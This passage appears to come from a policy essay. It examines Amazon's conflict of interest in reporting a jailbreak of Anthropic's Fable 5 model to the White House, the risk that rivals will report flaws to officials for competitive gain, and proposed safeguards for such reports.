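Amazon had conflicting interests when its chief executive told the White House about the Fable 5 jailbreak. Roytburg writes that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and that this stake had produced more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. But Amazon also develops its own models and sells other companies' models through its Bedrock service. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told her that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Another analyst, Dion Hinchcliffe, said Amazon was behind in developing the best models, so a setback for the leading developer would not hurt Amazon much.

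The suspicion seems weak in this case. Amazon stood to lose far more from a fall in Anthropic's value and from lost sales of Claude than it could expect to gain for its own models in a few weeks, and a report is usually more believable when it goes against the reporter's financial interest. Amazon's researchers also told Anthropic about the flaw.

The next report may come from a company with more to gain than Amazon. Google also owns part of Anthropic, and its Gemini models compete with Claude much more directly than Amazon's do. Anyone with an account can test a rival's model, and almost any model can be jailbroken. If a phone call to the right official can take a competitor off the market within a day, companies will have a reason to look for flaws in rival models and report them to US officials before telling the developer.

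The government can't ignore reports from a developer's rivals, because those rivals have the skill to find serious flaws. It could require them to declare their financial interests, give the developer the full report, and have CAISI reproduce the result before anyone restricts the model. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that the normal response is to tell the developer and let it repair the flaw. He complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding. Anthropic's planned severity scale could help, though the companies drafting it include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell models that compete with Claude.
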